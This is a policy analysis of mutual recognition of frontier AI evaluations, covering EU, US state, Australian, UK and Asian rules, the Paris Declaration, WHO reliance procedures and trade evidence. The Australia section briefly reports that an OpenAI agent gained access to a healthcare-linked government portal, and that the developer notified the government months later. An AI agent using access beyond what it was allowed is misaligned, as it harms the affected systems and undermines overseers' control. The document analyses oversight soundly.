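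Lawmakers did try to avoid repeated assessments inside the EU. Jacobs and colleagues trace this aim to early Commission papers, which warned that a product containing AI might have to go through separate procedures for the product and the AI. The Act combines the two, so the maker of a medical device adds the AI requirements to the assessment it already needs. Jacobs and colleagues criticise the result because the product's risk class determines how closely an assessor looks, and that class may not reflect the AI's risks. The same problem could arise in a recognition agreement. Assessors in A who are good at judging machinery may know little about the software inside it.

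The EU also has trouble setting up its own assessors. According to a 2026 Council of the EU document on the amendments, compliance has been harder than expected partly because national conformity assessment frameworks were established late. The amendments postponed the requirements for the listed areas to December 2027. Foreign assessors could help if European ones are scarce by then, but the Commission would have to conclude an agreement first. The EU and the US took more than two decades to fully implement their agreement on medicine factories.

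### General-purpose models in the EU

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, and developers do not need permission before releasing one. The strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models. CSIS summarises these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. The evaluation can be internal or external.

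The Act gives few details, so most of them are in the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. Developers that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

Foreign evaluators matter for the second exception. Suppose only three laboratories in the EU can test whether a model helps people to make biological weapons, and all three are busy. If a qualified laboratory in the UK is available, the developer should have to ask it before relying on the exception. Counting foreign evaluators therefore makes the code stricter, although people normally discuss recognition as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

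The AI Office is now working out who counts as a qualified evaluator. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the outcome. The Office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models), and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked the Office to clarify the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office may change its views as evaluation methods develop.

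The criteria in the Commission's summary concern competence and independence, not location. If the final system also disregards location, a laboratory in country A could earn a good score without a treaty between A and the EU. The EU would then be more open to foreign evaluators of frontier models, which could do the most harm, than to foreign assessors of face recognition software. The treatment differs because an outside evaluator of a frontier model supplies evidence to the developer and the AI Office, while a notified body assessing face recognition software issues a certificate with legal effect across the Union.

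A good score from an evaluator would not bind the AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. One ground for the Office's own evaluation is that the information it has gathered is insufficient. A thorough report from a foreign evaluator may therefore make a second evaluation unnecessary, but the Office decides whether to rely on it, so the EU keeps its authority.

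### The United States: voluntary tests and state laws

No federal statute requires a US developer to have its models evaluated before release. In the spring of 2026, the White House considered a compulsory process after Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the president's June order set up only a voluntary framework. CAISI, a US agency, tests models under agreements with five developers. Because these agreements are only between the agency and the companies, they do not bind foreign governments or give foreign evaluations any status in the US.

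CAISI can still use a foreign result if it finds it helpful, but a developer has no right to insist that it do so. CAISI worked with the UK institute on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and its staff can read a British report on a newer model.

Some states have gone further than Congress. The table compares their rules with the EU code on two points that affect recognition. It draws on a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026.

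| Rules | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Usually 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
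| Illinois, SB 315 | Required | Usually 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Neither California nor New York requires an outside evaluation that a foreign one could replace. A developer that used a British laboratory would simply disclose it. The first version of New York's bill required outside evaluations, and California's legislators added such a requirement to theirs in July 2025, but both states dropped it before the final text. Industry opposition was fierce in New York. Developers may have avoided a new cost, but they also gave up the chance to write a rule that would let one outside evaluation count in several places.

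Under SB 53, California's emergency services office can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow those instead. This is a form of equivalence, but it covers only incident reporting, and a developer could not use it to replace a Californian duty with one under EU law. The act also requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, which gives shared standards some influence without making any foreign result binding.

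A dispute over a foreign evaluation could arise first in Illinois, because its law requires outside evaluation. If a developer hired a laboratory in London, state officials would have to decide whether it met the state's conditions. They could reasonably ask how they would check the laboratory's independence, or how they would obtain its records if the evaluation turned out to be wrong. Accreditation under the global arrangement would partly address the question of independence, but not the question of access to records.

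Suppose an incident shows that an evaluation missed a dangerous capability, but nobody's life is in immediate danger. The reporting deadlines would let the developer tell New York after three days and California after fifteen, so officials in California might still trust the evaluation up to twelve days after those in New York learned it was unreliable. Countries that recognise each other's evaluations could face the same problem, and could avoid it by requiring the developer to inform all of them at the same time.

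### The same report may cover too little

European and American rules also differ in the models and risks they cover. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to CSIS, the research organisation Epoch AI had public estimates in May 2026 for three models above that level and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest duties would therefore cover all of these models, while the two states' laws would cover only three. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers often do not disclose how much computation they use.

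The smaller fifteen may have a European evaluation but no American one. An EU authority that wanted to rely on American work would find no evaluation required by state law. A US state that lowered its threshold could more easily rely on European work, since the evaluation done for the EU would already exist.

US state laws and the EU code cover overlapping but different risks. The state laws cover a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model committing serious crimes or cyberattacks with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over AI. The EU code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation. The US laws set a high threshold for a catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment.

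A report written for the EU would cover weapons, crime, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and an American authority could use the first four parts. A report written for a US state might contain only those four, so the AI Office would need a further evaluation of manipulation. That evaluation would not repeat earlier work, so it should not count as fragmentation. But the difference means that recognition across the Atlantic could save American authorities more work than European ones, which may affect how much each side is willing to offer in negotiations.

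### What the three federal bills would change

None of the three proposals before Congress is law. FRONTIER and MONITOR would use independent organisations as evaluators, while SAFE AI would use government evaluators, and this difference would affect what a foreign evaluator could do.

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress could allow British or Japanese laboratories to serve as independent evaluators by adding a short clause that admits foreign laboratories if they are accredited and give the regulator access to their records. Without such a clause, the regulator would probably have to decide case by case, and it might prefer laboratories within the jurisdiction of US courts.

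The SAFE AI Act leaves a smaller role for foreign evaluators, because American officials would do much of the work. Those officials could still read a report from the UK institute, and might use it to decide what to test first. Their evidence from inside a company could be very valuable to a foreign regulator, since they would see more than a private laboratory normally does. Their ability to share it would depend on secrecy rules.

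Any of the three would also give developers more reason to go to court. At present, CAISI can treat a British result as a hint because it has no legal effect. A regulator that blocked a release would have to defend its evidence, and the developer's lawyers would ask how officials could vouch for tests they had neither designed nor watched. This is a second reason, besides fear of blame after an accident, to think that licensing discourages recognition. Full logs and a chance to question the foreign evaluator would make the evidence easier to defend.

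### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia is about to decide much of this from scratch. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

An Australian parliamentary committee gave early advice in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's recommendations include placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This condition would work like a licence for training, so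 a company could avoid it by training a model in another country and then selling it in Australia.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and compulsory safeguards. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would have to strengthen their security, publish safety frameworks, report incidents and have their models independently evaluated. The regulator could impose significant penalties and would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government had already set up the institute to evaluate new capabilities and share information, as Ayres and Charlton announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. None of these descriptions mentions a licence for releasing a model.

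The announcement leaves open whether an independent evaluation done abroad would be enough. This matters for Australia because the companies that build the leading models are based elsewhere. If every evaluation had to take place in Australia, each developer would have to give an Australian laboratory deep access to a model that evaluators in the US or Europe had already tested. Developers might not agree to this for a small market.

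Parliament could instead let a foreign evaluation count under a few conditions:

- the evaluator is accredited or on the regulator's list;
- the report covers the version on sale in Australia;
- the regulator can see the full logs;
- the developer reports any later error or incident to Australia directly.

The regulator could then use its own staff for matters that foreign evaluators are likely to neglect, such as access to Australian government systems. The June incident is a reason to insist on the last condition, the duty to report. Australia's trouble was partly that it heard about the incident so late, and it could face the same delay if it accepted a foreign evaluation without that duty.

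Political pressure may push Australia towards a more national approach. The committee's final report contains more than 40 recommendations, and Dynamic Business summed up its direction in the headline *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. But Australia could write its own requirements and still accept foreign tests, just as countries with different chemicals laws accept the same data.

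### The UK and four Asian countries

The UK has one of the most experienced evaluators but little law for it to apply. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what is missing, including statutory powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop a model. No British authority decides whether a model can be released, so a foreign evaluation can have no formal effect on a release in the UK. If ministers introduced a power to stop models before a power to examine them, the UK would depend on evidence from developers and foreign authorities.

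South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce their models' risks and report the results to the science ministry. They do not need prior approval. Because developers prepare the reports themselves, they can include tests by a foreign laboratory, and the ministry can decide how much weight to give those tests.

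Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, relies on guidance and cooperation and contains no penalties for developers. Japan's AI institute evaluates models, but the law does not make release depend on the results. Singapore also relies on voluntary testing. It has published a comparison of its testing framework, AI Verify, with the US risk management framework, so companies can see which parts of their work serve both. The comparison reduces paperwork but does not oblige either country to accept a test result.

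China's rules come closest to a licensing system. Companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Much of the testing concerns prohibited content, so the difference in purpose described earlier would hinder recognition even without the registration system. No known Chinese rule accepts a foreign evaluation as a substitute.

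China takes part in discussions about common evidence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It examines public information on 24 countries and finds that most have better institutions than technical capacity for evaluation or verification. A country with a regulator but no capable evaluator needs foreign results, but it will also have difficulty judging which ones are good enough to recognize.

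### Agreements between government institutes

Government institutes have signed several agreements. The UK and the US signed one in April 2024 that provided for joint tests and staff exchanges. The EU AI Office and Singapore agreed later that year to share information and cooperate on testing, and the UK and Canada have since agreed to explore coordinated evaluations.

These agreements make it easier for officials to rely on each other's results, because officials who have tested a model together know how their partners work. The agreements do not create a duty to accept those results. In most cases they could not, because an institute without power over releases makes no legal decision in which a partner's results could count. Recognition between the EU and Singapore, or between the EU and the UK, would work mainly in one direction, because only the EU's AI Office has a law to enforce.

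The agreements also depend on politics. Despite its agreement with the UK, the US asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, though this request has since been reversed. A treaty guaranteeing access would give the institute more protection, although the US would probably want a national security exception.

If institutes specialise, as Belfield suggests, one may come to depend on another's results without anyone deciding to recognise them. Institutes should record when this happens so that they notice if the other institute's methods change or its reports stop.

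### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 contains the most recent international promise about evaluations. The text on Government.nl lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

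The declaration's signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. This wording provides for the recognition of standards, but not of evaluations. The French authorities could recognise the British test for help with biological weapons as a good standard, require a French laboratory to run it again, and still comply fully with the declaration.

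The wording also leaves the choice of standards to each country. If Canada recognises one standard and Japan another, developers have to comply with both. The declaration promises a common framework for evaluation, supported by common technical standards, which would reduce such differences, but it sets no date for this.

The promise about publication is more concrete. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Officials in a country without an evaluator could then at least compare what others have found.

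This corresponds to the weakest form of recognition, reading a report, since nobody has to act on what is in the repository. The repository is also limited to non-sensitive findings, which excludes much of what a licensing authority would want. In the earlier example, 6 of A's 20 tests used classified information, so the repository might contain only the other 14 results. Other countries could not rerun those 14 tests unless A also published the questions.

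The companies' commitments are also cautious. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that already restricts outside access could therefore argue that it is keeping its promise.

The declaration therefore creates no duty to accept a foreign evaluation, and because it is a diplomatic statement, no court or penalty enforces its other promises. It could still lead to such a duty later. If the signatories publish comparable results for a year or two, they will see how often their evaluators agree. They could use that record as good evidence for recognition agreements between countries whose results nearly always match, and to decide which tests to fix first where results often differ.

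### The OECD's reporting framework

Developers can also describe their safety practices in a common format without any government ruling on them. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Companies answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. A second version of the framework appeared in May 2026.

The French organisation CeSIA compared the new questions with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. In *Bridging frameworks*, Ségerie and Salter (2026) report that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partially with the EU requirements. About 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58) therefore align at least partially, so a company could expect its EU paperwork to match fewer than half of them reasonably well.

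The benefit is mainly that a developer can reuse much of the evidence it prepared for the EU's AI Office in its public report to the OECD. Ségerie and Salter do not suggest that such a report proves compliance with EU law, and it would be weak evidence because the developer writes it about itself. Officials in another country can use the report to find out which evaluations exist and then ask for the originals.

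The framework's common format also allows some comparisons between companies that operate under different laws. A company in Canada and one in France can answer the same question about outside testing, although only the French company's home market has binding rules for frontier models. Readers can see whether each company used an independent laboratory. To compare the laboratories' findings, they would still need the kind of detail that the institutes, in their guidance, ask evaluators to record.

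### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Faveri and colleagues recommend for certificates, appeared in 2023. It requires an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems it finds. An independent certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years with yearly checks. If the certification body is accredited under the global arrangement, customers abroad have good reason to trust its work.

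Of all the documents in this section, this certificate is probably the easiest to get accepted abroad. The requirements are the same everywhere, and auditors have decades of experience with similar standards for quality and information security. A bank in country B that wants to buy an AI product can accept a certificate issued in country A without asking its own government.

The certificate is readily accepted abroad partly because it covers procedures and not a particular model. Suppose auditors visit a developer in January and find that it follows its procedure for testing every new model. In June the developer releases a model that helps people write malicious software, which its tests were too easy to catch. The certificate can remain valid because the developer followed its procedure, though the auditors would expect it to investigate and improve the tests.

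An authority that licenses frontier models could use the certificate as evidence that the developer keeps proper records and will notice some of its own mistakes. It could then spend less time checking for these and more on the model. But the certificate does not prove compliance with the EU's rules for high-risk systems. European standards bodies are writing a separate standard for the quality management the AI Act requires, because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on the organisation's own aims and risks, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

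## Which countries take part, and on what terms

A company almost anywhere can ask a supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It is harder to take part in governing frontier models. A country can do so by helping to write the shared standard, having its own evaluations accepted abroad, or using other countries' evaluations.

| Kind of participation | What a country needs | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
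| Writing the standard | A seat in the body that drafts it, and experts who can follow the details | Tests that cover its languages and concerns |
| Having its evaluations accepted | A competent evaluator, access to models, and an authority that vouches for the work | Foreign customers for its evaluators, and easier exports for its developers |
| Using other countries' evaluations | Access to the reports, and a few officials who can judge them | Information about models that it could not test itself |

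A country can use foreign evaluations without conducting its own or helping to draft the standard. Suppose country E has no AI institute and took no part in the drafting. Its regulator can still read country A's report, question A's laboratory and decide whether hospitals in E may use the model. But E has no say in whether the tests cover its main language, and its own developers gain nothing abroad.

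Most countries can currently discuss principles at the UN, but they are absent when evaluators decide how many attempts a model gets or which languages to test. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum with the widest membership, first met in July 2026, and 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The detailed guidance on evaluations comes instead from the network of government institutes, whose ten members include one African country and none from Latin America.

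### Why layering could bring more countries in

Governments give up little under layering, since each keeps the final decision about every model. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a similar case for the UN's proposed risk management framework. He said that countries can use it to build their own safety institutions and that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

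Countries can also join in stages, as they do in the chemicals system. Country E could start by using foreign evaluations, then send officials to observe joint tests, and ask for recognition of its own evaluations once it has a laboratory. Meanwhile, it could get the capabilities it lacks from others, for example through the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose for their International AI Organization.

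### Why it could leave them out

The same design lists what every country should build. Gill said many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents. He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams deal mainly with cyberattacks, so the figures are only an indirect measure of the ability to evaluate AI.

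Better-equipped countries also have gaps. A partner in a recognition agreement has to pass on errors and incidents quickly, but Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Expert staff are scarce, and dividing them among countries makes the shortage worse. If a competent team needs 15 specialists and ten neighbouring countries have two each, none can run a full evaluation alone, but together they have 20 specialists and could run one. Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November similarly proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A regional evaluator could use such a pool, and the ten governments could accept its results.

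Access to models is harder to share. A developer may give an institute in a large market access to its unreleased model, but it has little reason to give E the same access. A regional evaluator would have more bargaining power because it could represent ten markets, but it would still have to convince developers that it can keep their secrets.

### Countries with frontier developers and countries without them

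A country with frontier developers gains most when other countries accept its evaluations. Its companies reach foreign markets sooner, and fewer foreign officials see how their models work. It gains much less from accepting other countries' evaluations, especially those of a country with no frontier developer and no access to unreleased models. Left to themselves, governments would probably settle on one-way recognition, in which countries that use models accept the evaluations of countries that build them.

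Countries without frontier developers want models that work and are safe under local conditions, and some influence if they are not. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted the power to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". Recognising another country's evaluations provides neither compensation nor the power to cut off a model. E could accept a sound report from A and still be unable to switch the model off, so it would need to write that power into a licence or purchase contract.

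Some countries worry more about missing out on AI's benefits than about its risks. A demanding evaluation of their own could delay a model that their schools or clinics need, so accepting a foreign evaluation would be faster.

Small countries also have something to offer in return. In November, the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the value of countries testing systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. Testers in Barbados can check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in a Caribbean creole, which a laboratory in country A can't easily do. Such tests require only the public version of the model, so they could be the first evaluations from a small country that others accept.

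### How small medicines regulators use foreign reviews

Medicines regulators in poorer countries have faced the same shortage of experts for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a procedure that lets them rely on reviews from elsewhere. One route uses the WHO's own "prequalification" of medicines, an assessment on which UN agencies and other buyers rely. It works like this:

1. The WHO reviews the data on a medicine, inspects the factory and may test the product.
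2. The manufacturer applies to a national regulator, follows the national rules and pays the national fee.
3. The WHO sends its findings to the regulator through a secure online platform. Only designated officials can open them, and they have to keep them confidential.
4. The regulator makes its own decision, and commits to doing so within 90 days.

WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* sets out the terms for products that WHO has prequalified. A second route uses reviews by regulators with high standards, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's *WHO collaborative procedure for registering medicines through reliance* explains that companies can give the national regulator EMA's full assessment and inspection reports, which are not public. Participation is voluntary on both routes, and a country can refuse a medicine that Europe has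 approved.

The results are good, though slower than the target suggests. WHO (2017) reports a median time to registration of 79 days under the first route, across 215 registrations between 2013 and May 2017. For medicines and vaccines on the second route, WHO (2026) reports yearly medians between 76 and 131 working days from 2021 to 2025. The fastest registration took five working days. All these figures include the time applicants took to answer questions, so the total could exceed the deadline even when the regulator met it.

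Those figures have no baseline, but a comparison of WHO prequalifications shows how much time reliance can save. The WHO relies on other regulators' reviews for some prequalifications. GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research, describes an analysis of about two dozen products in *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*. The average time to prequalification fell from 17 months to six when the WHO relied on a strict regulator's review.

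In South Africa, the national regulator reviewed the chemistry and manufacturing data for new medicines in 91 days when it relied on a foreign review, compared with 179 days for a full review. Applicants also answered the regulator's questions faster, in 34 days instead of 105. Part of the difference may be because a company that has already satisfied a strict regulator is likely to have a complete file.

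An AI version could give named officials in E the full report and logs from A under the same kind of confidentiality rules. They would check that the model on offer in E is the version that A tested, add a short test in E's language, and decide. Three things would need to change:

- **The deadline.** The 2025 median of 111 working days is about five months. That is acceptable for a medicine that patients will take for decades, but a developer may replace a frontier model sooner.
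- **The intermediary.** The WHO has its own reviewers, and regulators already trust it. No AI body has a comparable position, although the network of institutes could grow into one.
- **The reason to apply.** A manufacturer shares its file because it can't sell the medicine without national registration. A developer can often serve users in E over the internet without asking anyone.

National licensing may help recognition rather than block it. In medicines, small regulators receive the foreign review because a national licence is required. Without some legal requirement, E's officials might never receive A's report.

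Small regulators can also take part in an evaluation, not just read the report. Under an EU procedure for medicines intended for use outside the Union, the WHO and regulators from non-EU countries can nominate experts to take part in the European assessment. If E's experts joined A's evaluation in the same way, they could ask, before the report was final, for a test that matters in E.

### What trade agreements did to outsiders

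Recognition also affects countries outside the agreement. The best evidence comes from trade in manufactured goods. In *Regionalism in Standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2004) examined imports among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001, industry by industry. The sample covered 28 OECD members, which they treated as developed countries, and 14 developing countries that were large exporters.

The study recorded when each industry came under a harmonisation directive, mostly from the EU, or a mutual recognition agreement. It then estimated how trade changed, allowing for events that affected a whole industry in one country and for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance.

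The effect of a recognition agreement depended largely on whether it had restrictive rules of origin, which limit its benefits to products made in member countries. Without such rules, an outside manufacturer could have its product assessed once in a member country and sell it in all of them. In the table, the figures for members come from the study's main estimate, and those for outsiders come from a second estimate that separates developed from developing countries. The increases under open recognition are calculated from the study's coefficients.

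| Agreement | Trade between members | Imports from developed outsiders | Imports from developing outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation, per directive | +32% | +34% | −16% |
| Recognition open to products from anywhere | +89% | +128% | +186% |
| Recognition only for members' products | More than tenfold | −28% | −39% |

The tenfold increase looks more dramatic than it was, because members had traded very little in those industries before.

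Chen and Mattoo attribute the split under harmonisation to two kinds of cost. A single standard spares companies from redesigning products for each market, and companies in rich countries appear to spend more on redesign. A stricter standard raises the cost of each item, which appears to hurt companies in poorer countries more. The detailed results fit this explanation, as developing countries' exports fell by 22% to members that had to raise their standards but rose by 5% to members whose standards were already strict.

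The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. When Chen and Mattoo allowed for changing relations between pairs of countries, the gain to outsiders as a whole from open recognition shrank from 118% to 29%, while the loss from closed recognition grew from 38% to 51%. They also recorded whether an agreement existed, but not whether it worked. They classed the EU-US agreement as open, although officials never fully implemented several of its annexes. In the abstract of the published version, *Regionalism in standards* (2008), they conclude more cautiously that harmonisation "may reduce" the exports of excluded countries.

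An AI evaluation costs about the same however many customers the developer has. A €2 million evaluation would take 20% of the annual revenue of a company that earns €10 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns €10 billion. A strict shared standard could therefore also hurt small developers in poorer countries more, though for a different reason from the one in the study. The effect would be limited if the standard applied only to frontier models, since few of these countries have a company that builds them. It would grow if governments extended the same tests to applications.

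Trade figures also leave out safety. If imports fall because a new standard keeps dangerous products out, the standard is doing its job.

### UN, Chinese-led and regional initiatives

Several groups of countries are now working on AI, with overlapping members and different aims.

The UN has the widest reach. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, António Guterres argued in July that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology". At the Barbados summit on 23 November, he called on governments to develop, within a year, a risk management framework with independent oversight. It would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying it. The list does not include a duty to accept another country's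 results.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to do the work. The summit produced no negotiated agreement. Its call to action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for this purpose, and by July more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training and cooperation network.

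On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. These broad aims do not specify whether WAICO will write tests or whether its members will accept each other's results.

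Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. The UN is therefore not treating it as a rival. Whether it becomes one will depend partly on the tests it adopts. If WAICO used the same methods as the network of institutes, countries outside WAICO could eventually accept its members' results.

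In Southeast Asia, several outside powers are offering help at once. Within a few days in November:

- economic ministers from ASEAN, the region's association of states, signed an agreement to ease online trade across borders (Silvestre (2026), in *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*);
- Japan announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security (EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026));
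- Australia set out to promote its AI safety standards in the region, while helping the US to take control of AI supply chains from China (The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026));
- the region's banking associations agreed to work on a common baseline for governing AI in banks (Magsaysay (2026), in *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework*).

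The governments seem most interested in practical help. The OECD article *From dialogue to delivery* (2026), by four of the organisation's specialists, reports that officials at workshops in Bangkok asked how to set priorities, coordinate ministries and decide what to do first. A usable report on a model might help these officials more than another set of principles.

ASEAN also has members in both groups. Indonesia and Laos helped found WAICO, while Singapore belongs to the network of institutes. If ASEAN countries agreed to accept evaluations from one another's laboratories, they would have an interest in keeping the two groups' tests compatible.

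### Whether recognition within a group would create blocs

Suppose A, B, C and two other countries agree to accept each other's evaluations, while D and E stay outside. A full evaluation costs €2 million, so before the agreement any developer had to pay €10 million to enter all five markets. Afterwards, a developer in A pays €2 million. If the group accepts results only for models from its own members, a developer in D still pays €10 million, which is €8 million more than the developer in A. If a laboratory in the group can test any model for all five countries, the developer in D also pays €2 million.

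Chen and Mattoo observed this difference between closed and open agreements. Baldwin had warned in *Regulatory Protectionism, Developing Nations and a Two-Tier World Trade System* (2000) that rich countries would form closed agreements to recognise each other's rules and tests, leaving developing countries in a second tier. The gap would be widest for advanced products, because they face the most regulation. Frontier AI would fit that description well.

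Standards can also exclude outsiders more completely than tariffs. An article on the economics site VoxEU points out that a company can pay a tariff and still sell its product, but can't sell at all if it doesn't meet a compulsory standard. In a video message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that market access for AI should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, which came out of his own summit earlier that month. Anyone could meet this condition by signing, but countries that had no part in drafting the principles would have to accept them as written or see their developers lose sales.

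Two separate groups need not be expensive. If ten countries formed two groups of five, each open to models from anywhere, a developer would need two evaluations instead of ten and pay €4 million instead of €20 million. This saving is 89% of what full recognition would achieve. The greater danger is that a developer in one group would have to show its model to evaluators in the other. If the US and China were in different groups, their governments might well forbid that. Each group would then license only its own models, and news of a dangerous flaw found in one group might not reach the other in time.

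Recognition would reinforce that division more than cause it, since the distrust already exists. Countries such as Indonesia have more to lose, because they may want models from both sides. Indonesia would have to choose if each group refused to recognise a country that also worked with the other. If both groups accepted any competent laboratory, they could compare results in Indonesia.

### What open accession rules would change

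International trade law does little for excluded countries. Chen and Mattoo note that WTO rules on regional tariff agreements are at least meant to protect outsiders, while the rules on standards encourage countries to recognise each other but contain no mention of those left out. They propose banning restrictive rules of origin that have no legitimate reason, and requiring countries that adopt a stricter common standard to explain why an international standard or a milder one would not be enough.

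A recognition agreement for AI could contain its own safeguards:

- It publishes the conditions for joining, and any country that meets them can join.
- A country can join for a single type of test, and add others later.
- Members decide on an application by a fixed date and give reasons for a refusal.
- Results from a recognised laboratory count wherever the developer is based.
- Countries that only use evaluations receive the reports and prompt notice of errors, and can propose tests.

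The rule on the developer's location would probably be the most useful rule for outsiders, because it helps them before they have any institutions of their own. A developer in D could use a laboratory in A immediately, while D might need years to build one that the group would accept.

Members would need to limit sensitive tests to partners whose security they have checked. They could keep the rest of the agreement open, provided they don't label ordinary tests as sensitive to keep competitors out.

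Open rules also don't lower the cost of meeting them. If the conditions require a laboratory with 15 specialists, E can't join alone, however fair the procedure is. Members could let several countries qualify through one regional laboratory and admit trainees to joint tests. They could also help pay for this, and in return they would get evaluations in languages that their own laboratories rarely test.

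## Whether recognition makes oversight more or less consistent

If an agreement accepts results from any recognised laboratory, a developer in a country without one can still get its model tested. But the same rule lets every developer look for the least demanding laboratory. Whether recognition makes oversight more consistent depends on how the agreement's members prevent this and which aspects of oversight they want to be consistent.

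### Rules, tests and decisions

Rules are consistent if every country applies the same requirement, testing is consistent if a model gets the same result at every laboratory, and decisions are consistent if authorities treat equally dangerous models alike.

Recognition can improve one kind of consistency and worsen another. Suppose countries A and B both refuse any model that completes 45% or more of a set of cyberattack tasks. A developer in each country has a model that can complete 50%. B's laboratory measures this correctly, but A's laboratory is worse at elicitation and measures only 40% for either model. With recognition, each developer uses the laboratory in its own country.

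| | Model from A | Model from B |
|---|---|---|
| A's decision without recognition | Release | Release |
| B's decision without recognition | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both countries' decision with mutual recognition | Release | Refuse |

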